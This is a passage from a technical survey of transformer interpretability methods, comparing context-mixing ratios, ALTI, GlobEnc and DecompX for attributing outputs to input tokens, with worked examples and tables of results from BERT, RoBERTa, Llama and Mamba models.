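The value and output matrices may themselves shrink vectors. To estimate this, they suppose that all heads share one set of attention weights, so that the heads' matrices merge into a single map, $f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$. They then feed it a random vector whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected squared length of such a vector is $d$. After the map it is $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the map's singular values, meaning the factors by which it stretches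 or shrinks vectors along its principal directions. The expansion rate is therefore about

$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k=1}^d \sigma_k^2}{d}}.$$

A rate below 1 means the map shrinks a typical vector. Averaged over layers, the rate is 0.88 in BERT-base and 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which also has a much higher ratio. The relationship between rate and ratio is less clear across the full set of models. The last column is the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues did not compute this correlation for RoBERTa because its training text is hard to reconstruct.

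| Model | Layers | Expansion rate | Ratio without layer normalization | Ratio with layer normalization | Correlation with frequency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 0.24 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 0.42 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 29.6% | 27.2% | 0.19 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 20.9% | 18.7% | −0.02 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 22.3% | 18.8% | −0.54 |
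| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 19.1% | 14.9% | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 19.6% | 16.2% | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.8% | 19.7% | – |

Within the BERT family, models that shrink vectors have lower ratios. But RoBERTa-base has the second-lowest ratio in the table, even though its map lengthens vectors in every layer, by 30% on average. A low ratio therefore doesn't require the matrices to shrink vectors.

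It isn't sufficient either. If the attention output in BERT-base came entirely from other tokens and were 0.88 times as long as the input, the ratio would be $0.88/1.88$, or 47%. Getting down to 22.3% takes a further shortening by a factor of about three. (The estimate is rough in any case, since real vectors inside BERT don't look like random draws.)

Part of that factor may arise because high attention weights tend to fall on short vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's special tokens in 2020. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same tendency in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of −0.29 between the logarithms of attention weight and relative vector length over all tokens, heads and layers.

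Averaging probably accounts for some of it too, though the expansion rate does not include this effect. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, the equally weighted average of 16 perpendicular vectors of the same length is a quarter as long as each vector. How much this contributes in BERT depends on how closely its value vectors align, which the 2021 experiments did not measure.

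Layer normalization lowers the ratio further in BERT-base, from 22.3% to 18.8%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this drop to the learned weights $\gamma$. The drop is about as large in BERT-large and RoBERTa-base but almost absent in RoBERTa-large (19.8% to 19.7%), so neither this design nor a larger size guarantees it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also note that models with fewer layers mix more in each layer, which makes sense because a two-layer model can bring in context only twice. The evidence for an effect of depth is suggestive at best, though, because the deeper of the two RoBERTa models has the higher mixing ratio, and the BERT models differ in width as well as depth.

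### Masked tokens and frequent words

The ratio tends to fall with depth. The rank correlation between layer number and average ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. Masked tokens depart from this pattern in the middle and later layers of BERT-base, where their ratio is 19–30%, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall.

This fits the training task. A masked token's starting vector contains no information about the hidden word, so the model has to build its prediction from context. For most other tokens, the model has to reproduce a word that is already in the input, and preserving the input vector is a good way to do that. The difference between masked tokens and the rest is also clearer when the calculation includes the skip connection and normalization, which is some evidence that the fuller measure captures a real effect.

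The classification token is harder to interpret. In most of the BERT models, its ratio peaks in the last layer or the one before it. Kobayashi and colleagues connect this with BERT's use of the token in the task of judging whether one passage follows another. Both RoBERTa models were trained without this task, and the token's ratio peaks in their first layer. However, BERT-large was trained with the task, and its ratio also peaks in the first layer.

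In BERT-base, the ratio also correlates with a word's frequency rank, at −0.54. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so common words tend to take in more context, while rare words tend to keep more of their own vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this to a standard practice in text summarization, where giving less weight to common words improves the representation of a text. They also found in 2020 that common words send shorter vectors to other tokens. Together, the two findings suggest that BERT-base gives less weight to common words both as sources and as recipients.

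This result does not hold in small models. The correlation is stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), but it vanishes in BERT-medium and is positive in the three smallest models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only models with enough capacity learn to discount common words. The strength of the effect is uncertain even at BERT-base's size, because the 25 retrained copies averaged −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

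Layer normalization affects this correlation much more than it affects the average ratio. Without it, the correlation is −0.84 in BERT-base and averages −0.79 across the 25 copies. In BERT-small, including normalization changes the correlation from −0.22 to 0.19. Normalization moves the average ratio by two or three percentage points, but it can evidently change which tokens have high ratios, so comparisons of individual tokens should include it.

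### Does a low ratio mean that attention matters little?

Several earlier studies had found that removing many attention heads, or replacing their learned patterns with uniform attention, can leave performance almost unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio explains this, since the skip connection and normalization greatly weaken the effect of attention. This is plausible for removed heads but less so for uniform attention, which still moves information between tokens. The experiments with uniform attention show that the exact pattern often doesn't matter, but they don't show that the mixing is weak.

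More importantly, a short vector can carry the information a prediction needs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested BERT on sentences like "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb hidden. Only the word "pictures" shows that the verb should be "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after further training on the task. The information about "pictures" must have reached the hidden verb's position through attention, since no other part of a layer connects positions.

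The 2021 scores, however, give the deciding words so little weight that BERT would seem unable to use them. This is partly because the test rescales each token's scores to add up to one, and the token's own summand takes up most of the total. The study's own method sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the output of the whole layer changes direction. In every layer, it gives the deciding words more weight than the 2021 scores do. The 2021 scores, when multiplied across layers, are also poor predictors of the effect of deleting words.

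*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also objects to the ratio itself. The ratio counts the whole skip connection vector as the token's own, but above the first layer that vector already contains context from the layers below. A ratio of 18.8% therefore measures how much new context one attention block adds. Most of the context in a late layer arrives through the part that the ratio counts as preserved.

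Small additions of context accumulate quickly across layers. As a crude calculation, suppose that each of BERT-base's 12 layers replaced 18.8% of a token's vector with context. After the last layer, $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of the original vector would remain. The same calculation gives about 2% for BERT-large, which has a lower ratio but twice as many layers.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure the accumulation in BERT-base. For each token in each layer, they computed how sensitive its vector is to each input token, and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For 30% of the tokens in the last two layers, the largest share came from a different input token.

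Even after one layer, these figures show far more mixing than the ratio does. The two measures differ in several ways. Brunner and colleagues add up sensitivities token by token, so opposing influences do not cancel. Their gradients also include an input's effect on the attention weights and the feed-forward network. But a gradient measures the effect of a slight change to an input and ignores the input vector's length, which Kobayashi and colleagues criticize. Neither set of numbers should be treated as the true amount of mixing.

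Kobayashi and colleagues cite a different result from the same study in support of their low ratio. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a token's vector in the last layer back into its input vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. The closest match was the right token 93% of the time. This result is consistent with little mixing but doesn't require it. The map only has to tell a token apart from the few dozen others in its text, and Brunner and colleagues found that this often remains possible when other tokens have contributed more to the vector than the token itself.

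Evidence from current decoder models also suggests that a relatively short contribution can be important. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the vector it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. This relative length drops sharply around the middle of the model, most of all for attention. They then skipped layers one at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probabilities. Skipping a late layer changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an early one, but it changed predictions for later tokens much less. Each skip removed a layer's feed-forward network along with its attention, so the experiment does not isolate attention, and most of the results come from ten math problems.

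Attention sinks give a more direct test of whether short vectors matter, because their value vectors are among the shortest in the model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually scaled the first token's value vectors down to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model became steadily worse at predicting text. They attribute this to the vectors' direction, since removing the vectors also removes the cancellation they provide. Because the experiment changed nearly every layer at once, it shows that these short vectors matter together, but not whether any single one does.

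The effect of removing attention layers depends on the task. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) describes a method that removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, which are roughly the layers with a low ratio. It cites results in which removing eight attention layers lowered average accuracy over several tasks only from 0.703 to 0.697 for a Mistral model and from 0.682 to 0.681 for a LLaMA model. Removing eight feed-forward layers instead lowered accuracy to 0.534 for Mistral and 0.619 for LLaMA. These results support a modest version of the inference, that a model can often do without the attention layers that change its vectors least.

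In document search the order is reversed. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) removed layers from E5-Mistral, which turns texts into vectors that a search system can compare. When the model lost 16 attention layers, with no retraining, its scores fell nearly to zero on several datasets, but it remained moderately effective on many of them when it lost 16 feed-forward layers instead. The search model lost twice as many attention layers as the other two models, which may explain some of the drop. But that cannot explain why removing feed-forward layers did less harm than removing the same number of attention layers.

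## Scoring by closeness to the output: ALTI

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, keeps the same summands but scores them by closeness instead of length. The nearer a token's summand lies to the block's output vector, the higher its score. Ferrando and colleagues use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, entry by entry. Write $\|v\|_1$ for the Manhattan length of a vector, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Token $j$'s score for output token $i$ is then

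$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - T_{i,j}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - T_{i,k}\|_1\big)}$$

The zero vector is at distance $\|\tilde{x}_i\|_1$ from the output, so the numerator is how much closer the summand is to the output than the zero vector is. A summand farther from the output than the zero vector scores zero. Dividing by the total makes each row of the contribution matrix sum to one.

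In the worked example, the output $(1,1,-1,-1)$ has a Manhattan length of 4:

| | Summand | Distance to output | 4 minus distance | ALTI share | Share of vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0.75, −1, −0.75) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 78% | 57% |
| Token 2 | (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5) | 3 | 1 | 22% | 23% |
| Token 3 | (−0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0% | 20% |

Token 3 contributes almost as much as token 2 if we measure contributions by the length of each summand. But ALTI gives token 3 a score of zero, because its summand points away from the output, at an angle of 114 degrees.

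The calculation treats each entry separately. If the output's entry is 1, a summand's entry of 0.5 counts for 0.5, 1 counts for 1, 1.5 counts for only 0.5 because it overshoots, and −0.5 counts for −0.5. A summand can therefore score lower because it is too long. If it points exactly along the output but is twice as long, it scores zero, because it is as far from the output as a zero vector is.

### Spread-out summands and clustered outputs

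Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for preferring distance to length, one of which is that the vectors inside a transformer tend to cluster around a common direction, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors also cluster, more in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

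Even a modest average cosine is a strong sign of clustering in a space with this many dimensions, because the cosine between two random 768-dimensional vectors has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the averages in real models with the range that random vectors produce and finds them far too high to be chance.

Ferrando and colleagues measured the attention block's outputs and the summands separately, on 500 samples from the movie-review dataset SST-2. The outputs cluster, but the summands are much more spread out, and in the first layers they point almost evenly in all directions. Two summands of equal length can therefore move the sum toward the output by very different amounts.

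The spread in the summands' directions is enough to support this argument against using length, since length would be a fair measure if they all pointed the same way. The clustering of the outputs does not strengthen the argument, and it creates a difficulty for ALTI. If every output contains a large component that is much the same whatever the text, ALTI credits a token for supplying that component as well as for anything specific to the sentence.

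The argument also doesn't depend on anisotropy being a defect, and researchers no longer agree that it is one. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that some earlier conclusions relied on fragile measures, and suggests that the structure of language may favor clustered vectors.

### A few very large dimensions

The other reason is that a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest, and Euclidean length squares every entry before adding. In a vector with 767 entries of size 1 and one of size 30, the large entry makes up 54% of the squared Euclidean length but only 4% of the Manhattan length.

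Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how far such dimensions can distort a comparison. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions produces 88% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed it, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. The paper reports similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. But these dimensions influence the model's behavior less than they influence the two measures. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero in the final layer hardly changed the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT.

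Their results also link the two reasons. They conclude that anisotropy comes from these few dimensions, not the whole space. If so, the outputs share a common direction largely because of a few large entries, and a distance based on squared differences would mostly measure whether a summand matches those entries.

Very large values are still common in recent models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 24 checkpoints from eight model families. In 20 of them, they found entries that were both larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median entry of the same token's vector. Three of the four exceptions belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose values are much smaller overall.

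For entries this extreme, the Manhattan distance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An entry 1,000 times the median adds as much to the squared Euclidean length as a million median entries, and as much to the Manhattan length as a thousand. The largest value that Chen and colleagues recorded, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, is about 22,000 times the median.

### The zero cut-off

ALTI detects that token 3 opposes the output but then sets its contribution to zero, the same score it would give a token whose summand was a vector of zeros. A normalized dot product would keep the sign. Mickus and colleagues apply this measure to network components, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone apply it to tokens. In the example, it gives the three tokens 87.5%, 25% and −12.5%. These shares also sum to one, with no cut-off. Along the direction of the output, tokens 1 and 2 together supply 112.5%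 of its length, and token 3 takes away 12.5%.

Ferrando and colleagues neglect summands beyond that distance without arguing for the cut-off. The cut-off does help with rollout, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Because it keeps every share nonnegative, the products are still proportions. If negative shares were allowed, two of them would multiply to a positive one.

With this cut-off, tokens that work by cancellation disappear from the scores. The first token in Llama-3.1-8B works partly this way, and ALTI will usually give it a score of zero wherever its vector points against the block's output. In their deletion tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank tokens by the absolute value of the signed share, so a strongly opposing token counts as important. They compared this ranking with attention weights and length-based scores but not with ALTI, so the tests don't measure how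 much the cut-off loses.

The cut-off also removes some summands that point partly along the output. This is easiest to see with Euclidean distance. Write $o$ for the output and $t$ for the summand. The summand gets a positive score only if $\|o-t\| < \|o\|$. Squaring both sides and canceling gives

$$\cos(o,t) > \frac{\|t\|}{2\|o\|}.$$

A summand as long as the output scores above zero only if it lies within 60 degrees of the output, while a much shorter one scores above zero even at almost 90 degrees. The dot product is positive at every angle below 90 degrees, whatever the summand's length.

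The biases can also affect ALTI's shares, because ALTI measures distance to the full output, which includes the normalization bias $\beta$ even though it does not come from any token. In the worked example, a bias of $(-1.2, 0, 0, 0)$ would change the output to $(-0.2, 1, -1, -1)$, with a Manhattan length of 3.2. Token 2's summand stays the same, but its distance to the output now equals that length, so its share falls from 22% to zero and token 1's rises to 100%. The effect is this large because the vector has only four entries. In a real model, a sign change in a single entry would rarely matter so much, unless the entry were one of the very large ones.

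*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends the score to translation models, where attention also covers the source sentence. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) apply it to GPT-2 and Llama 2 and keep the cut-off. They chose the score because it is simple and had worked in practice, for example in detecting translations that the source text doesn't support.

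Ferrando and Voita also changed the order of operations. The original method adds a token's vectors from all the heads and then scores the sum, while theirs scores each head's vector separately and adds the scores. If two heads produce opposite vectors for the same token, the vectors cancel in the original method and add nothing to the token's score. The later version can count the one that points toward the output and drop the other.

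### Testing the score by itself

To isolate the effect of the score, Ferrando and colleagues ran deletion tests with three versions of the method: vector length, ALTI with Euclidean distance, and ALTI with Manhattan distance. All three use the same summands and combine the layers by rollout. The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better. IMDB contains longer movie reviews and Yelp contains business reviews. In the agreement task, the model judges whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

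| Model | Dataset | Vector length | ALTI, Euclidean | ALTI, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| | IMDB | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| | Yelp | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| | Agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| | IMDB | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| | Yelp | 0.064 | 0.108 | 0.138 |
| | Agreement | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.390 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.332 |
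| | IMDB | 0.175 | 0.254 | 0.304 |
| | Yelp | 0.093 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| | Agreement | 0.315 | 0.357 | 0.382 |

(For BERT on Yelp, the main results of the same study give 0.255 for Manhattan ALTI, not 0.221. Either figure is well above the one for vector length.)

Replacing length with Euclidean closeness improves the score in all twelve cases. The smallest gain is 13%, for DistilBERT on agreement, and the score more than doubles on several of the review datasets. Sufficiency, where lower is better, also improves in every case. For BERT on SST-2, it falls from 0.180 to 0.045.

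The choice of distance matters less. Manhattan distance beats Euclidean in eleven of the twelve cases, by as much as 0.063 for RoBERTa on IMDB. The differences are small for BERT, and Euclidean is ahead by 0.002 on agreement. BERT's sufficiency scores are identical with either distance on three of the four datasets.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the distance matters less in BERT because its vectors are less anisotropic. They didn't test this, and the evidence on large dimensions is mixed. The clustering in BERT is indeed weaker than in RoBERTa. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing a single dimension changed the pattern of similarities much more in the last two layers of BERT than in those of RoBERTa. If the Manhattan distance helps by limiting the influence of such dimensions, one might have expected BERT to benefit more. (Their measurements are of whole layers in models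 without further training, so they don't settle the question.)

It is also unclear how much of the larger gain, from length to closeness, comes from accounting for direction. ALTI gives a token's own summand a much larger share than length does. In the earlier example of a 122-token passage, the other tokens have 72% of the total length. If all the summands are perpendicular, Euclidean ALTI gives the other tokens only 3%, close to the 5% that the dot product gives.

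This difference grows when rollout multiplies the scores across 12 layers. If only 28% stays in place at each layer, almost nothing is still in place after all 12, compared with about two thirds if 97% stays at each layer. With so little left in place, the scores of different input tokens can easily blur together, so some of ALTI's advantage may come from keeping tokens apart across layers. A length score sharpened to the same degree, for instance by squaring the lengths before normalizing, would be a useful control, but the published comparison doesn't include one, or a version of ALTI without the cut-off.

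Results from Mamba models, which replace attention with a running state that they update at each token, suggest that closeness isn't always the better score. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits these models' outputs into one vector per token, which requires an approximation. Pitorro and Treviso trained models to copy a sequence, so the correct source of each copied token was known, and checked which score ranked it highest. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a correct token outranks an incorrect one.

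| Model | Score | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-1 | ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Mamba-2 | Vector length | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Mamba-2 | ALTI | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Scoring by vector length works clearly better than ALTI in Mamba-2, while in Mamba-1 the result depends on the measure. This doesn't contradict the BERT results above, because both the architecture and the test are different, but it is evidence against treating ALTI as the better way to score summands in general.

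### Stability across training runs

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether ALTI gives similar explanations for similar models. They fine-tuned ten versions of BERT on SST-2, differing only in their random starting weights, and compared the token rankings for every pair of models. They measured the rank correlation over all tokens and the overlap between the top 25% of tokens in each ranking, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Identical sets have an overlap of 1, and two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.14. On both measures, ALTI's rankings agreed more closely than those of the gradient methods. The paper reports these results only as plots.

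The test assumes that two models which compute the same function should receive the same explanation. Models trained from different starting points give the same prediction for most sentences, but they may reach it in different ways, and a faithful method would then have to give different explanations. A method can also easily be stable without being faithful. For example, one that always ranked the longest words first would produce the same ranking for every model. The result is therefore more useful as a check that ALTI isn't especially sensitive to the training run than as evidence that its scores are right.

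This result is compatible with the findings of Mickus and Vázquez, who saw large differences between translation models that varied only in their random start. They tracked the relative length of each part of the output, and its angle to the whole, during training. These properties were related to a model's overall translation quality, but the relation was often much weaker for individual sentences. Two models could differ in these lengths and angles and still rank the words of a movie review in much the same order. A ranking of tokens from one model is probably safer to generalize than the lengths and angles of the vectors behind it, though the evidence for this comes from one architecture and one dataset of short reviews.

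## Past the attention block: GlobEnc and the feed-forward network

The summands that Kobayashi and colleagues derived in 2021, which ALTI also uses, add up to the output of the attention block. In a BERT layer, that output then passes through the feed-forward network, a second skip connection and a second layer normalization. These steps add no information from other tokens, but they can change how much each token contributes, because the vector at each position already mixes contributions from several tokens, and a later step can enlarge one token's part while shrinking another's.

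### How GlobEnc reaches the end of the layer

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, carried the 2021 summands through most of these remaining steps. Write $\mathrm{FF}$ for the feed-forward network and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the attention block's output. The rest of the layer computes

$$u_i = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FF}(\tilde{x}_i), \qquad \text{layer output} = \mathrm{LN}_2(u_i).$$

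The second skip connection is easy to split because it carries $\tilde{x}_i$, which is already a sum of one term $T_{i,j}$ for each input token $j$. Each term goes to its own token. In the attention block, the skip connection carries a vector from position $i$ alone, so all of it goes to token $i$.

The feed-forward output is harder, because the network contains a nonlinear function. GlobEnc leaves this output out of the token vectors. The second normalization, with learned weights $\gamma_2$, then turns each summand into

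$$E_{i,j} = \frac{T_{i,j} - m(T_{i,j})}{s(u_i)}\odot\gamma_2 ,$$

and token $j$'s contribution score is the Euclidean length $\|E_{i,j}\|$. Rollout combines the layers.

The network's output is still part of $u_i$, so it affects the standard deviation $s(u_i)$. Modarressi and colleagues point out that the network keeps some influence this way, though only slight. Every vector in a row is divided by this same value, so the network can scale the whole row but cannot change any token's share of it. The shares differ from those in the 2021 scores only because of $\gamma_2$ and the second subtraction of the mean.

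### Adding one component at a time

To find out which components matter, Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT-base on three classification tasks and scored the input tokens with eight versions of the method. They used rollout for every version and took the row for the classification token in the last layer. Their reference was gradient times input for the true class, with each token's vector of scores reduced to its length. The table shows each version's average rank correlation with this reference.

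| What the scores include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, skip connection fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, skip connection as measured by GlobEnc | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, skip connection fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
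| Vector lengths, attention and skip connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including the skip connection helps a lot only when its strength is measured. On SST-2, fixing the strength at half raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.48, while measuring it raises the correlation to 0.73.

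The gain also depends on combining layers. In the last layer alone, the correlation on SST-2 is 0.40 for attention only, 0.41 with the skip connection and 0.41 for GlobEnc. Larger differences appear only when rollout multiplies the matrices of all 12 layers, probably because this compounds any error in how much each layer preserves.

The strangest row is the one that adds the first normalization, which is exactly the 2021 method. Although it accounts for more of the attention block, the correlation in BERT-base falls from 0.73 to −0.21, then rises to 0.77 when the other normalization is added. The same pattern appears in other models. On SST-2, the three steps give 0.77, −0.07 and 0.83 in BERT-large, and 0.54, −0.24 and 0.64 in ELECTRA-base, a relative of BERT trained to detect replaced words.

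Rollout doesn't create the drop by itself. Modarressi and colleagues also compared the contribution matrices of single layers with a gradient-based measure of how each input vector affects each output vector. The version with only the first normalization again agreed with it much less than the others did. (This check covered only 256 sentences, because the gradient calculation took about two hours. Computing all of their own scores for the same sentences took five seconds.)

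### Opposing outlier weights

Modarressi and colleagues propose an explanation based on the learned weights of the two normalizations. Most weights in a normalization are similar, but a few are outliers, which they define as at least three standard deviations from the mean. They found large negative correlations between the outlier weights of the two normalizations in the same layer, so where one stretches a dimension, the other tends to shrink it. They suspect that these effects partly cancel when the calculation includes both normalizations.

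We can show how this could happen by changing the worked example's learned weights, which were all 1. We give the first normalization a weight of 4 on the first dimension and the second a weight of ¼ on the same dimension. We leave the feed-forward output out of the vectors, as GlobEnc does.

| Where the lengths are measured | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first normalization, all weights 1 | 57% | 23% | 20% |
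| After the first normalization, weight 4 on the first dimension | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| After the second normalization, weight ¼ on the first dimension | 53% | 24% | 23% |

Stretching the first dimension increases the shares of tokens 2 and 3, whose vectors have most of their length in that dimension. The second normalization undoes only part of this, because it subtracts the mean before applying its weights, and the stretched entry has already shifted the mean. Without the subtraction, the shares would return to their original values. In a vector of 768 numbers, one large entry shifts the mean far less, so opposing weights could cancel almost completely.

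According to this explanation, the 2021 method measures vector lengths after one step stretches a few dimensions and before another shrinks them again, so those dimensions can dominate the scores. This fits the earlier finding that the first normalization hardly changes BERT's average context-mixing ratio but substantially changes which tokens have high ratios. Modarressi and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for instance by leaving out the outlier dimensions to see whether the correlation recovers.

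### Does the second normalization make the scores more faithful?

Ferrando and colleagues also tried adding the second normalization to ALTI and found that it made a negligible difference. In ten versions of BERT trained on SST-2, they masked or removed the most important tokens one at a time, and the prediction fell almost equally fast with and without the addition. They report similar patterns for other models and datasets.

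Outliers could explain this too, since a few large entries affect the Manhattan distance much less than they affect Euclidean length. The two measures differ noticeably only in vectors with hundreds of entries, so the worked example is too small to show the advantage. Raising the first weight to 4 in that example changes ALTI's shares from 78%, 22% and 0% to 72%, 28% and 0%, a shift as large as the one in the length shares.

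A simpler reason for the contrast, however, is that the two studies used different tests. GlobEnc's high correlation with gradient times input shows that the two methods rank tokens similarly, but this is not direct evidence that GlobEnc is faithful. In the deletion tests of Ferrando and colleagues, gradient times input had a comprehensiveness of 0.199 for BERT on SST-2, compared with 0.317 for ALTI. A method that ranked tokens exactly as gradient times input does would therefore do worse than ALTI on this test.

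The same study makes it possible to compare vector lengths with one normalization and with both on a deletion test. These are the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Dataset | First normalization only | Both (GlobEnc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.174 |
| BERT | IMDB | 0.148 | 0.207 |
| BERT | Yelp | 0.082 | 0.118 |
| BERT | Agreement | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.161 |
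| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.157 | 0.240 |

Adding the second normalization helps in four of the six cases and hurts slightly in the other two. It seems to matter more for lengths than for ALTI, as the outlier explanation predicts. But these differences are much smaller than the swing from −0.21 to 0.77 in correlation with gradients. That correlation evidently overstates both how bad the 2021 scores are and how much the second normalization improves them.

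### Dividing the output of one neuron

GlobEnc still does not show what the feed-forward network does with each token's part. Mickus and Vázquez list three ways researchers have dealt with the network's nonlinear function: leaving the network out, replacing the function with a straight line near the actual input, and studying only models whose function has convenient mathematical properties.

The difficulty arises separately in each neuron, meaning each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of BERT-base's network. A neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function $g$ to the total. In BERT this is GELU,

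$$g(X) = X\,\Phi(X),$$

where $\Phi(X)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $X$. Large positive totals pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero.

Suppose token A contributes 2 to a neuron's total and token B contributes −1. The total is 1, and the neuron outputs $g(1) = 0.84$. Applying $g$ to each token's contribution separately gives 1.95 and −0.16, which add up to 1.80 rather than 0.84, so dividing the output between the tokens requires another rule.

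DecompX, the later method of Modarressi and colleagues, draws a straight line from the origin through the point $(X, g(X))$ at which the neuron is operating. The slope of the line is $g(X)/X$, and each token's part $x_j$ becomes

$$x_j\,\frac{g(X)}{X}.$$

In the example the slope is 0.84, so A gets 1.68 and B gets −0.84. These add up to the neuron's output because the line passes through the operating point.

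In their 2023 study of feed-forward networks, Kobayashi and colleagues instead divide the output by integrated gradients. They let all the parts grow together from zero to their actual values and average the slope of $g$ along the way. They describe DecompX's line as a coarse approximation and their own division as free of approximation. For a single neuron, however, the two rules are identical:

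$$x_j\int_0^1 g'(tX)\,dt \;=\; x_j\,\frac{g(X)-g(0)}{X} \;=\; x_j\,\frac{g(X)}{X},$$

since $g(0)=0$. The average slope of a curve between two points is just the slope of the straight line between them.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) had already made this connection for functions that pass through the origin, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a corresponding result for a whole layer, where the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT is an older method that uses the ratio of a neuron's change in output to its change in input.

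Modarressi and colleagues assume that the function never decreases. GELU decreases for some negative inputs, but the derivation doesn't need this assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically, although by the identity, one division per neuron would give the same answer.

For GELU, the slope $g(X)/X$ is $\Phi(X)$, a number between 0 and 1. Each neuron scales every token's part by the same factor, so A's part remains twice the size of B's. The network changes the balance between tokens only because this factor differs between neurons. Suppose one neuron's input is 2, all from A, and another's is −2, all from B. The first neuron multiplies A's part by 0.977, giving 1.95, and the second multiplies B's part by 0.023, giving −0.05.

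### Where the bias makes a difference

DecompX and the 2023 method can still assign different shares, because they treat biases differently. A neuron's total normally includes a bias as well as the parts from tokens. If the bias in the example is 1, the total is 2 and the slope is 0.98.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023 | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
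| DecompX | 2.61 | −0.65 | – |

Kobayashi and colleagues keep the bias as a separate term, so A's part is twice as large as B's. DecompX first divides the bias among the tokens by its AbsDot rule. A gets two thirds of it, because A's part is twice as large, and B gets one third. This gives 2.67 and −0.67 before the slope is applied, and A's final part is four times as large as B's. (In a full network, AbsDot calculates one fraction per token from the whole vector, not a separate one for each neuron.)

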